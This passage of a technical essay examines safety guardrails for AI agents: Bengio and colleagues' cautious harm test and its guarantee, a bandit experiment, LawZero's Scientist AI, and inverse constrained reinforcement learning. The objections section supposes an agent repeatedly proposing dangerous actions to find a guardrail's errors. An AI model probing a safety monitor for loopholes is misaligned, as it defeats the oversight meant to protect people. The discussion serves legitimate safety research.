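| 1 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.02 |

The average is 0.07. The cautious test gives 0.90 at $\alpha = 0.01$, 0.50 at $\alpha = 0.05$ and 0.02 at $\alpha = 0.1$. With a threshold of 0.05, the averaged test refuses the action, but the cautious test at $\alpha = 0.1$ allows it because that test has dropped both theories that predict serious harm.

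The household robot assigns a 5% posterior probability to the carpet being forbidden, so under the averaged test the probability that crossing causes harm is 5%. Under the cautious test, it is 100% if $\alpha$ is 0.05 or less, and zero otherwise. Once a theory is in the plausible set, its exact weight no longer matters, so a 49% posterior probability would also give 100%.

For a single action and a trusted posterior, the average is the right number for minimising expected harm. The cautious test is more useful when the theories predict the same data. Bengio and colleagues describe a case where, under one theory, $H$ means that harm has occurred and, under another, that somebody has recorded harm. While the records are accurate, both theories predict the same data, so their relative weights never change. Suppose the agent proposes to disable the recorder, and the first theory, which counts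 this as harm, has 10% of the weight. The harm probability is then 10% under the averaged test. Under the cautious test it is 100% if $\alpha$ is small enough to keep that theory, so the first attempt at tampering is blocked.

### What Proposition 4.5 guarantees

The main theoretical result concerns the cautious test. It assumes a finite or countably infinite list of theories that includes the true one, $\tau^*$. Its position on the list is $i^*$, and its prior probability $P(i^*)$ is above zero. The true theory generates the observations $Z_{1:t}$, which don't have to be independent, so they can include the results of the agent's own earlier actions. Write $h_{i,t}(x)$ for the harm probability that theory $i$ gives after $t$ observations, and $I^\alpha_t$ for the plausible set at that time. The proposition requires $\alpha < \delta\,P(i^*)$. Under that condition, there is a probability of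 at least $1-\delta$ that this inequality never fails, whatever the time $t$ and whatever the situation and action $x$:

$$h_{i^*,t}(x) \;\le\; \max_{i \in I^\alpha_t} h_{i,t}(x)$$

The left side is the unknown harm probability under the true theory, and the right side is the highest harm probability in the plausible set after $t$ observations, which a program can in principle compute. Here $\delta$ is the largest permitted probability that the inequality ever fails, and the threshold $C$ now serves as the risk level.

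The proof tracks $W_t = 1/P(i^* \mid Z_{1:t})$, the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior weight. If the data come from the true theory, the expected value of $W_t$ never increases. By Ville's inequality, the probability that $W_t$ ever reaches $1/\delta$ times its starting value is then at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory's weight never falls below $\delta\,P(i^*)$. This bound is greater than $\alpha$, so the true theory stays in the plausible set, and the maximum over the set is at least the true theory's own value.

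The $1-\delta$ is a frequency over data, meaning that if the same true theory generated many separate histories, the bound would hold throughout at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of them. The posterior probability that the bound holds, given the history that actually occurred, can be very different. Suppose one theory has a prior probability of 0.5 and a hundred others have 0.005 each. With $\delta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.04$, the condition $\alpha < \delta\,P(i^*)$ holds only if the first theory is true, in which case the bound holds in at least 90% of histories. But before any data arrive, the plausible set contains only the first theory, so the probability that it includes the true one is 50%.

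To cover the other hundred theories, $\alpha$ would have to be below 0.0005. In general, designers need to know a lower limit on the true theory's prior weight to choose $\alpha$. With a finite list, they can use the smallest weight on the list. With an infinite list, the weights approach zero, so no single $\alpha$ covers every theory. If the prior halves with each extra bit in a theory's description, a 100-bit theory has a prior weight of about $10^{-30}$, and a plausible set that is sure to include it would also include some very strange theories. The guarantee also depends on the true theory being on the list.

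Two other bounds in the paper don't use the plausible set. The first divides the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability by $\delta\,P(i^*)$. It is often useless because it can easily exceed one. For example, with $\delta = 0.05$ and a prior weight $P(i^*)$ of 0.01, the bound is 2,000 times that product. The second, Proposition 3.3, assumes independent observations from a fixed distribution and theories that all make different predictions. After enough data, the theory for which this product is largest gives a harm probability at least as high as the true one. The proposition doesn't specify how much data is enough.

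### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these ideas on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms with unknown average payouts. Each of the ten arms has a random subset of ten possible features. A hidden list assigns each feature a value of one point or zero. An arm's average reward is its number of valuable features, and each payout adds random noise with a variance of one. The agent knows every arm's features but not the hidden list, so there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ theories of what the list contains, all equally probable at the start.

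If a payout exceeds a limit $E$, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. $E$ is the average reward one would expect from the best arm, so the most rewarding arms are also the most dangerous. This imitates a conflict between profit and safety. Pulling an arm whose average reward is 1.28 below the limit causes an explosion 10% of the time.

An episode lasts up to 25 steps. At each step, a guardrail removes the arms that its test classifies as too dangerous, and the agent picks among the rest, usually favouring those with higher expected rewards. If no arm is left, the episode ends. The experiment compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes for different thresholds: the averaged test, the cautious test of Proposition 4.5, a test based on Proposition 3.3, and a "cheating" test that uses the true theory.

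With a low threshold, the cheating guardrail allowed almost no explosions and the averaged test allowed none. With higher thresholds, the agent often died under the averaged test, and it generally earned less than under the cheating one. The results of the cautious test depended strongly on $\alpha$:

- When $\alpha$ was close to 1, the guardrail rarely refused anything, and explosions were frequent. The agent earned more up to a point, but at $C = 0.1$ early deaths began to reduce its reward.
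- At middling values, the results resembled those of the averaged test. Sometimes there were more deaths and less reward, and sometimes the opposite.
- When $\alpha$ was close to 0, the guardrail refused almost every action even at the higher thresholds. There were few deaths and little reward.

The test based on Proposition 3.3 was about as restrictive as the cautious test with a low $\alpha$, although the bandit problem violates the proposition's assumptions.

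The theoretical guarantee applies only at the restrictive end of this range. With 1,024 equally probable theories and $\delta = 0.05$, $\alpha$ must be below 0.00005. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer the cautious test to the average in a problem like this one, where the true theory is on the list and the program can compute the posterior exactly.

A separate check measured how often the cautious estimate was at least as high as the true harm probability. The agent chose arms uniformly at random for 10,000 episodes, with no refusals or deaths. Proposition 4.5 guarantees a frequency of at least $1 - 1024\alpha$, which guarantees nothing once $\alpha$ reaches about 0.001. At larger values of $\alpha$, the observed frequency was still far above this bound. But for actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large $\alpha$ usually led to an underestimate, and the overall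 frequency was high because of the less dangerous actions. A designer who chose $\alpha$ by the overall frequency alone could end up with a guardrail that is wrong mainly about the most dangerous actions.

### From one action to a whole episode

Even the cheating guardrail, which knew the exact harm probability of every arm, allowed many deaths at $C = 0.1$. Bengio and colleagues explain why in a footnote. If every action has a harm probability of 0.1, the probability of an explosion at some point in 25 steps is

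$$1 - (1-0.1)^{25} \approx 0.93$$

Keeping the risk for the whole episode at 0.1 would require a threshold of about 0.004 per action, or about 0.0001 for an agent that takes a thousand actions. The calculation treats the chance of harm at each step as independent. If the harm depends on one unknown rule, as with the carpet, repeating the action adds less risk or none.

A sequence of actions can do harm even when no single action looks dangerous. An agent might read a file of passwords and later send a long email, and only the combination leaks the passwords. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) objects that existing guardrails for language models mostly judge individual outputs, whereas in settings such as therapy the harm often builds up over a conversation. *DreamGuard* (2026), a guardrail for language-model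 agents, tries to address this by scoring each proposed action for immediate danger and for the risk accumulated over the history so far, then passing, holding or blocking it. Both scores come from a single learned model rather than a posterior over theories.

*From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) replaces the per-action threshold with a test of whether the action would leave the agent in a state from which it could still avoid failure. These states form a safe set, and from any of them the guardrail can replace the proposed action with a safe one. This matters when refusing is itself dangerous, as in a car at motorway speed, which can't simply decline to steer. The method detects the action that makes an accident unavoidable, even if the accident happens many steps later. But the result depends on the agent's estimate of the relevant state.

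### Objections and the replies to them

The cautious test may forbid far too many actions. Under some simple theories, a harmless action will wrongly count as harmful however much data the agent collects. If the guardrail keeps stopping the robot from crossing the carpet, the robot may never get the evidence that crossing is allowed. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem and suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour. That would help with actions the mentor takes, but it would still be uncertain whether untried actions are harmful.

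Computation is another difficulty. The bandit has only 1,024 theories, but a useful theory of the world would be too large to write out, and there would be too many to list. They suggest amortised inference, which means training a neural network in advance to estimate the posterior quickly when the guardrail needs it. They also propose working with partial theories, much as a person imagines a few ways a risky decision could go wrong before making it. They concede that approximating the plausible set is much harder than approximating the posterior, which is a practical argument for averaging.

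A learned estimator will also make mistakes, and the agent may find them. Suppose the estimator wrongly approves 1% of dangerous actions and its errors are independent. An agent that keeps proposing different dangerous actions then has a 63% chance of getting one approved within 100 attempts. The 2024 paper raises this problem without offering a solution.

### The Scientist AI guardrail

Bengio has continued this work at LawZero, a research organisation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that would make predictions without pursuing goals and could serve as a guardrail for other AI systems. It would estimate the probability that an output violates *at least one* plausible interpretation of a safety rule. This can be stricter than either of the earlier tests. If an output has a 4% chance of violating each of two equally probable interpretations,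 and no outcome violates both, the average and the maximum are both 4%, but the probability of violating at least one is 8%.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed version. Its predictor estimates the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language, averaged over the possible explanations. The guardrail relies on this average to reflect any dangerous reading of the rule, and on a conservative threshold to allow for errors. It no longer looks for the most cautious plausible theory.

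The threshold also applies to how much releasing an answer would raise the log-odds of harm, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The guardrail estimates the probability of harm, $p$, with and without releasing the answer, and withholds the answer if the increase in log-odds is at least the threshold. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but the guardrail estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number would cause harm, so the system declines to answer.

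Measuring the increase avoids blaming the system for harm that would have happened anyway. But adding 0.7 to the log-odds raises the probability of harm from 1% to 2%, or from 30% to 46%, so a fixed threshold allows a much larger absolute increase when harm is already likely. The comparison also assumes that withholding is the safe choice. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues say designers need to supply a different conservative default for an agent in the middle of a task.

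The paper distinguishes the threshold for one release from a limit on the whole deployment, $A_{\text{safe}}$. It acknowledges that many individually acceptable releases could together exceed that limit. If a hundred releases each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.1 and the increases added up, the probability of harm would go from one in a million to about 2%. Designers could divide the total allowance among the releases, but the paper leaves the method to future work. It assumes that the guardrail would keep the whole deployment within the limit if the predictor matched the posterior exactly.

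As for mistakes in the estimator, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues recommend a safety margin and refusal when uncertainty is large. They also argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would exceed $A_{\text{safe}}$ despite the guardrail. Their theorem bounds the probability of this by

$$C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

When untrained, randomly initialised predictors are grouped by their approximate error on the training objective, $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the greatest factor by which training can increase that share. They expect both to be small, because a dangerous predictor has to underestimate harm in a coordinated way and training never rewards a prediction for its consequences. But they say neither can be computed directly in practice.

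The paper's example is a chatbot that harms 100 users over 100 critical turns each. If 1% of predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 errors is $10^{-20000}$. The theorem doesn't assume independence, but this illustrative figure depends heavily on it. If a single blind spot in the guardrail caused all 10,000 errors, the share could be as high as 1%. The paper excludes honest mistakes caused by limited data or computing power. It also excludes adversarial queries, so it doesn't answer the objection about an agent that searches for loopholes.

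LawZero does not appear to have published a test of this guardrail on a language model yet. The 2026 paper is theoretical and leaves empirical validation to future work. An experiment on LawZero's *Research* page uses language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, but it tests whether they can detect disturbances to their internal activations. In July 2026, LawZero announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components of Scientist AI. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that attaches to existing models.

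Testing such a guardrail requires running it with the agent. Ray (2026) shows in *What Can Be Enforced?* that recorded runs without a guardrail may not be enough to determine how often it would miss harmful actions or block harmless ones, because an agent may propose something different after a refusal. If the distribution of proposed actions stays fixed, calibration on a finite sample can certify an error rate, though sometimes only by blocking every action.

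## When the posterior probability can be trusted

A chance constraint limits a number that a program computes from a model. For violations to be rare in practice as well, four premises have to hold:

- The true constraint is one of the hypotheses.
- The prior probabilities match how often each constraint occurs.
- Demonstrators choose their actions in the way the likelihood assumes.
- The program computes the posterior accurately.

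If outcomes are partly random, the model of the dynamics has to be accurate too.

### What follows if every premise holds

Suppose the true constraint $\theta$ is a random draw from the prior, and the demonstrations $D$ are then a random draw from $P(D \mid \theta)$. The agent sees only $D$ and chooses a plan $x(D)$ whose posterior violation probability is at most $\delta$. Summing over everything the agent might have seen gives

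$$P(\text{violation}) = \sum_D P(D)\,P\big(x(D) \text{ violates } \theta \mid D\big) \;\le\; \sum_D P(D)\,\delta = \delta$$

When each repetition has a new constraint and new demonstrations, the long-run share of violations is therefore at most $\delta$. The planner may choose $x(D)$ by any method, because the inequality holds for each set of demonstrations separately.

Among 77,000 households, the household robot's prior odds of 1 to 76 correspond to 1,000 that forbid robots and visitors to cross the carpet and 76,000 that don't. In the households with the rule, two visitors in a row walk around the carpet. In the other 76,000, each visitor walks around it half the time, so both do in about 19,000. The robot therefore sees two detours in about 20,000 households, and the carpet is forbidden in 1,000 of them, which matches the 5% that Bayes' rule gives. Statisticians call this match between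 stated probabilities and actual frequencies calibration.

With $\delta$ at 5%, the robot crosses the carpet in all 20,000 households and breaks the rule in 1,000. In the other 57,000, it has seen a visitor cross, which proves under the strict model that crossing is allowed. Overall, it breaks the rule in 1,000 of 77,000 households, or 1.3%.

### No promise for each constraint

Those 1,000 households are also the only ones that forbid the carpet. The robot breaks the rule in every household that has it. The 1.3% is the average of a 100% violation rate in those households and a zero rate in the others.

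The same can happen at any risk level. If $\delta$ is 1% and a rule has a posterior probability of 0.5%, the agent may ignore the rule and will then break it whenever it is real.

Let $r(\theta)$ be the frequency of violations when $\theta$ is the true constraint, averaged over the demonstrations. The guarantee limits only the prior average, $\sum_\theta P(\theta)\,r(\theta) \le \delta$. Since no term in the sum is negative, each constraint satisfies

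$$r(\theta) \le \frac{\delta}{P(\theta)}$$

If a constraint has a prior probability of 20% and $\delta = 0.01$, violations occur at most 5% of the time. If the prior probability is 1% or less, the bound is at least 100%, so it rules out nothing. The guardrail theorem of Bengio and colleagues also depends on the prior weight of the true theory.

A stricter guarantee would require $r(\theta) \le \delta$ for every constraint, whatever its prior probability. In the carpet example, a forbidden carpet always produces two detours, so after seeing two detours the robot could cross at most 5% of the time. The robot can meet this requirement by crossing only after it sees somebody else cross. It then uses three quarters of the permitted carpets if it watches two visitors, and 97% if it watches five. This rule doesn't require a prior, but it fails if visitors sometimes cross forbidden carpets, and it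 keeps the robot out of every place nobody visits.

The prior-averaged guarantee may satisfy a manufacturer that counts violations across all its robots, but it gives no protection to an owner with an unusual rule.

### What an error in the posterior costs

Let $P$ be the right posterior and $Q$ the one that the program uses. The total variation distance between them is

$$\eta = \max_A |P(A) - Q(A)| = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_\theta |P(\theta) - Q(\theta)|$$

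where $A$ can be any set of hypotheses. It is the largest disagreement between the two posteriors on any yes-or-no question about the constraint. It is zero if they are identical and one if they have no hypothesis in common.

Every plan violates some particular set of hypotheses $A$. If the program finds that $Q(A) \le \delta$, then

$$P(A) \le Q(A) + \eta \le \delta + \eta$$

The same bound applies to a policy's joint violation probability. Because $V(\theta)$ lies between zero and one, changing the weights from $Q$ to $P$ can raise its average by at most $\eta$, the total weight that moves.

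With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\eta = 0.05$, the bound is 0.06, six times the level the designer chose. Even a posterior that is never wrong by more than five percentage points can't guarantee a 1% limit. To guarantee 1%, the program has to plan with a limit of $0.01 - \eta$, so $\eta$ must be below 0.01. If $\eta$ is 0.004, the planning limit is 0.6%.

The bound describes the worst case, in which all the missing weight belongs to hypotheses that the plan violates. Planners tend to find such cases because they search for plans that look acceptable. Suppose twenty shortcuts each have a true risk of 6%, and the program rates nineteen correctly and one at 1%. If $\delta$ is 1%, only the misrated shortcut meets the limit, so the planner takes it.

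Designers can't usually calculate $\eta$, because they don't have the right posterior, but they can compare the posteriors from several plausible models. With only two hypotheses, $\eta$ is the difference between the probabilities that the two posteriors give for the carpet being forbidden. After two detours, that probability is 5% if the routes are equally good and 85% if the carpet is a valuable shortcut, so a designer who doesn't know which is true could have an $\eta$ of up to 0.80. Drawing more samples reduces sampling error but doesn't reduce this difference.

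### A missing constraint or a mistaken prior

Suppose the robot considers two hypotheses, that the carpet is permitted or that it is forbidden. The owner's real rule is that people may cross it but robots may not. Each visitor who crosses lowers the posterior probability that the carpet is forbidden. The computed risk soon falls close to zero, so the robot crosses the carpet, breaking the rule each time. Further demonstrations by people only lower the computed risk further.

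If the right posterior gives probability $m$ to constraints not on the list, and otherwise agrees with the program's posterior, then $\eta = m$. In the worst case the plan violates all the unlisted constraints, and its violation probability is $m + (1-m)\delta$. For $m = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$ this is 0.0595, just under $\delta + \eta = 0.06$. A designer can add a hypothesis for "some other rule" with weight $m$, but then has to decide what that rule forbids. If it forbids everything, a plan can pass only if $m \le \delta$.

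Informative demonstrations reduce the error caused by a mistaken prior. If 10% of households forbid the carpet but the program assumes 1.3%, the correct probability after two detours is 31%, while the program reports 5%. After ten detours, the correct probability is 99% and the program reports 93%. A survey of owners would correct the prior directly.

### Demonstrators who do not fit the model

A visitor who finds the carpet unpleasant walks around it whether or not it is forbidden, so the detours are no evidence that it is forbidden and the right probability stays at 1.3%. A program that assumes the two routes are equally pleasant doubles the odds at every detour and reaches 93% after ten, so the robot gives up a harmless shortcut.

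The opposite mistake is dangerous. If the designer assumes that visitors dislike the carpet when they are actually obeying a rule, the program reports 1.3% instead of 93%. Watching more visitors may not reveal which explanation is right because, as Liu and colleagues point out, different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. Most inverse constrained reinforcement learning methods avoid this problem by assuming the reward is known.

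People also break rules without noticing. Suppose the probability that the carpet is forbidden is 50%, and a visitor crosses it. The strict model reduces the probability to zero, so the robot may then cross at any risk level. If 5% of visitors absent-mindedly cross a forbidden carpet and 50% cross a permitted one, the probability should fall only to 9%. If the visitor never looks at the floor, the crossing is not evidence either way, and the probability should stay at 50%.

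*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) proposes a model of demonstrators that allows for such inattention. It replaces the Boltzmann model's single noise level with a separate number for each feature of the task, measuring how consistently the person pursues that feature. The number is near zero for features the person neglects. The paper is about inferring rewards, but a penalty for stepping on the carpet could be one of the features. If its number is zero, neither crossing the carpet nor going around it changes the odds. The designer no longer has to assume that the demonstrator attended equally to everything, but needs a way to find out what the demonstrator was attending to.

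Assuming the wrong noise level can also make the posterior probability unreliable. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that an expert who is more or less random than the learner assumes behaves like one with the assumed randomness and a rescaled reward. The resulting loss of reward grows with the square of the mismatch, so it is small when the mismatch is small. Posterior probabilities can be much more sensitive. The 85% for the valuable shortcut should be 28% if the visitors are twice as noisy as assumed, and 99.95% if they are half as noisy.

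The likelihood also treats visitors as independent. Suppose the odds that the carpet is forbidden start out even, and five visitors cross it, each ten times as likely to do so if it is permitted. Treating their crossings as independent reduces the probability that it is forbidden to 0.001%. If four of them were just following the first, the probability should be 9%.

### Places that nobody visited

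Suppose all the demonstrations take place downstairs, and the robot now has to fetch something from the attic. Write each hypothesis as a pair $(\theta_{\text{down}}, \theta_{\text{attic}})$. No sensible route between two downstairs rooms passes through the attic, so the likelihood depends only on $\theta_{\text{down}}$. If the prior also treats the two parts as independent, then

$$P(\theta_{\text{attic}} \mid D) \propto P(\theta_{\text{attic}}) \sum_{\theta_{\text{down}}} P(D \mid \theta_{\text{down}})\,P(\theta_{\text{down}})$$

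The sum is the same for every attic rule, so the posterior for the attic equals the prior, and a thousand more demonstrations downstairs would not change it. Suppose one designer sets the prior probability that the attic is forbidden at 0.5% and another sets it at 5%. At $\delta = 1\%$, the first designer's robot enters the attic and the second designer's robot stays out.

Methods that don't use a prior need some other rule for such places. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) describe how two common rules fail. If the agent treats every undemonstrated state as unsafe, it becomes very conservative. If it rates these states at about 0.5, it may enter them for a large enough reward. In the usual model, a path's likelihood is proportional to the exponential of its reward times the safety ratings of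 its steps, so a rating of 0.5 offsets only 0.69 units of reward. A chance constraint doesn't allow this trade-off, because a step with a 50% violation probability fails at any $\delta$ below 0.5, however large the reward.

The SafeQIL algorithm is designed to keep the learned value of an undemonstrated action below that of the nearest demonstrated one. Its safety rating estimates how likely a state is to belong to the demonstrated distribution. That measures how familiar the state is, so a designer can't use it as the probability that the state is permitted.

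*Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields* (2025) instead takes the prior from a language model's knowledge of which objects are risky near each other, then updates it with the places and detours people choose in videos. The designer therefore doesn't have to invent a prior for every room. But the method assumes that general knowledge about danger applies in the robot's surroundings, and it would miss a rule specific to one household, such as one about the attic.

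### Filling the gaps with generated data

*Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Liu, 2024) relaxes the assumption that the demonstrations cover the relevant states. Xu and Liu train one generator on the expert's paths and another on the learning agent's paths, which may violate the constraint. They label paths generated by the first as permitted and those generated by the second as forbidden, then train the constraint model on both sets. To allow for random dynamics, the agent limits its average cost over the worst runs instead of over all runs.

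In three grid worlds where a random action replaced the agent's own 1% of the time, the agent using the new method violated the constraint in 13%, 9% and 34% of runs. The rates for VICRL, an earlier method that learns a distribution over constraints but doesn't account for random dynamics, were 35%, 33% and 45%. With random actions only 0.1% of the time, the new method's rates were 9%, 7% and 38%.

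The generated paths seem to help in these grids, but they contain no new observations of the expert. They make the constraint model more certain about unvisited states, and that certainty is justified only if the generators and their labels are accurate for those states. Xu and Liu acknowledge that the method lacks a rigorous theoretical analysis. It has no proven violation level to compare with $\delta$, and its lowest violation rate is still 7%.

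Zhang and colleagues treat a variation on the expert's path as a violation if its predicted reward is higher. A lemma justifies this if the expert's path earns the most reward of any permitted path. If a variation broke no rule and the agent then continued in the best permitted way, the whole path would be permitted, so it could not earn more than the expert's. Any variation with a higher total reward must therefore break a rule somewhere.

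This relaxes the premises that the dynamics are known and that somebody has collected unsafe data, but the lemma assumes a globally optimal expert, a known reward and correct predictions of the motion and the later reward. A visitor who avoids the carpet out of personal preference breaks the assumption of an optimal expert. The shortcut scores higher under the assumed reward, so the program marks it as a violation.

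In five simulated robot tasks, between 92% and 100% of the variations that the program treated as violations contained a real one. The lemma's assumptions therefore held well enough there, with experts that computers had trained on the stated reward. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the true reward with a learned approximation. The table gives the average number of steps in violation out of 1,000:

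| Task | True reward | Learned reward | Learned reward trained to match the true gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with a speed limit | 2.8 | 7.1 | 2.3 |
| Ant with limits on its joints | 15.3 | 89.4 | 67.0 |
| Hopper with a limit on its foot | 17.6 | 65.1 | 37.3 |
| Half-cheetah with a barrier | 54.3 | 133.5 | 51.1 |
| Walker with a speed limit | 74.3 | 138.0 | 100.2 |

An imperfect reward more than doubled the violations in four tasks and nearly doubled them in the fifth. Matching the gradients helped in all five, but it requires the true reward. In a separate test with a single demonstration, the method estimated the half-cheetah's barrier at −2.98 and the ant's at −2.05, when both were actually at −3. The ant's demonstrations were further from optimal.

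The expert's own path reveals little about other places. When Zhang and colleagues trained the constraint on expert data alone, it ranked unseen states about as well as chance, or worse, in four of the five tasks. For the ant with a speed limit, it accepted 99% of the transitions in a test set, although only 77% were permitted. The constraint rejected every transition when trained on the variations alone, and accepted 68% when trained on both the variations and the expert data.

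### Asking for a confidence level

An agent with few demonstrations can allow for its own uncertainty by using a stricter constraint. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lets the designer choose a confidence level and aims to return a constraint that is, with that confidence, at least as strict as the true one.

The program compares a path with each expert path and converts the results into fractional counts for and against the path being permitted. These counts determine a beta distribution, which describes the uncertainty about what share of people would judge the path safe. After 8 counts in favour and none against, a method that used the mean would give 0.90. At 90% confidence, the new method gives 0.77, the value that the share exceeds with probability 0.9. After 98 counts in favour, the mean is 0.99 and the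 new method's value is 0.98. The constraint loosens as evidence accumulates, so if it is still too strict for the task, the designer knows to collect more demonstrations.

The method relaxes the assumption that there is enough data for a single best estimate. It assumes that the reward is known, the experts never make mistakes, and the network's counts fairly measure the evidence. The paper states that the method still can't guarantee that the agent will obey the true constraint.

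At 70% confidence, the violation rate fell below 30% in four of five simulated robot environments. In the fifth, a pendulum task, all the methods tested failed. In a walking task at 80% confidence, the rate fell below 20% with 100, 200 and 300 expert paths. Raising the confidence from 30% to 90% reduced both violations and reward.

These violation rates do not confirm the confidence levels, although Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues take them as confirmation. The 70% is the probability that the learned constraint is strict enough, whereas the rates measure how often runs lead to violations. A constraint that is slightly too loose might lead to violations in only 10% of runs, so the rate could stay below 30% even if the learned constraint were always too loose. A direct test would repeat the learning many times and count how often the learned constraint was at least as strict as the true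 one. The highest confidence level tested was 90%, far below the 99% that corresponds to a 1% limit.

### Measuring calibration

They also measured calibration, using 250 permitted and 250 forbidden paths in each environment. They sorted the paths into five groups by predicted probability, compared the average prediction in each group with the actual frequency, and averaged the gaps. Their method had smaller gaps than VICRL in four environments and similar ones in the pendulum task. They attribute VICRL's poor results to its approximation of the posterior, which would violate the fourth premise and might not be fixed by extra demonstrations.

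Five groups are too coarse for a small $\delta$. Suppose the program gives half the paths in one group a 1% probability of being forbidden and the other half 19%, while 10% of each half are actually forbidden. The average prediction is also 10%, so the measured gap is zero. But the paths rated at 1% are forbidden ten times as often as predicted, and a planner with $\delta = 0.01$ would choose those paths.

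A better test would count violations only among plans that the planner accepts. If 299 independent plans produce no violation, a designer can be 95% confident that the violation rate is at most 1%. Each plan needs its own true constraint, so the test requires 299 households, not 299 runs in one household. The constraints also have to come from outside the model. In the 500,000 quadrotor trials of Chou, Ozay and Berenson, they came from the planner's own posterior.

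### Guarantees averaged over real problems

Conformal prediction uses such a set of test cases to give a guarantee that doesn't require a prior. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros, 2026) applies it to robots with known obstacles and unknown dynamics. The paper relaxes the assumption that the dynamics model is accurate, but doesn't address inferred constraints.

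They draw 100 planning problems at random, each with its own obstacles, start and goal. For each problem, they run several plans on the real system and record the largest distance between the predicted and actual paths. For a failure level of 10%, they take the 91st smallest of the 100 distances, then enlarge every obstacle and shrink the goal by that amount. If a new problem comes from the same distribution, its largest distance is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking. The chance that it exceeds the 91st smallest is therefore 10 in 101, just under 10%. If it doesn't exceed that value, a plan that clears the enlarged obstacles also clears the real ones.

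The argument assumes that new problems resemble the calibration problems, rather than that the model is accurate. The proof also requires the largest error over all workable plans. Computing this is impractical, so the experiments use ten plans per problem.

In 100 new problems with a simulated quadrotor, about 80% of plans reached the goal safely when the required level was 30%, and 100% did when it was 90%. Without the margin, about 55% succeeded. These percentages include only problems for which the planner found a plan. The theorem applies to all problems together, so the failure rate among executed plans could in principle exceed the stated level. For example, if the planner found plans for half the problems and all the large errors fell in that half, a 10% failure level would allow 20% of executed plans to fail. The experiments showed no sign of this.

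Natraj and colleagues stress that the probability is an average over planning problems, not a guarantee for each task. A robot could fail every time in narrow corridors and still meet the 10% level if they are rare. Chance constraints averaged over a prior have the same weakness, but Natraj and colleagues average over a real population of problems instead of the designer's prior.

A designer could try the same procedure on inferred constraints. The robot would infer the rules in each of 100 households from demonstrations, and the owner would then reveal the true rules. The designer would record how much extra margin the robot would have needed to obey them, and use the 91st smallest margin in new households. The designer would not have to trust the hypotheses, the prior or the model of the demonstrator, as long as the new households resembled the old ones. For a 1% limit, 100 households would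 be just enough, and the designer would have to use the largest margin. A 0.1% limit would require 999 households. The procedure also needs owners who can state their rules or judge proposed plans, and households with unusual rules could still account for most of the remaining failures.
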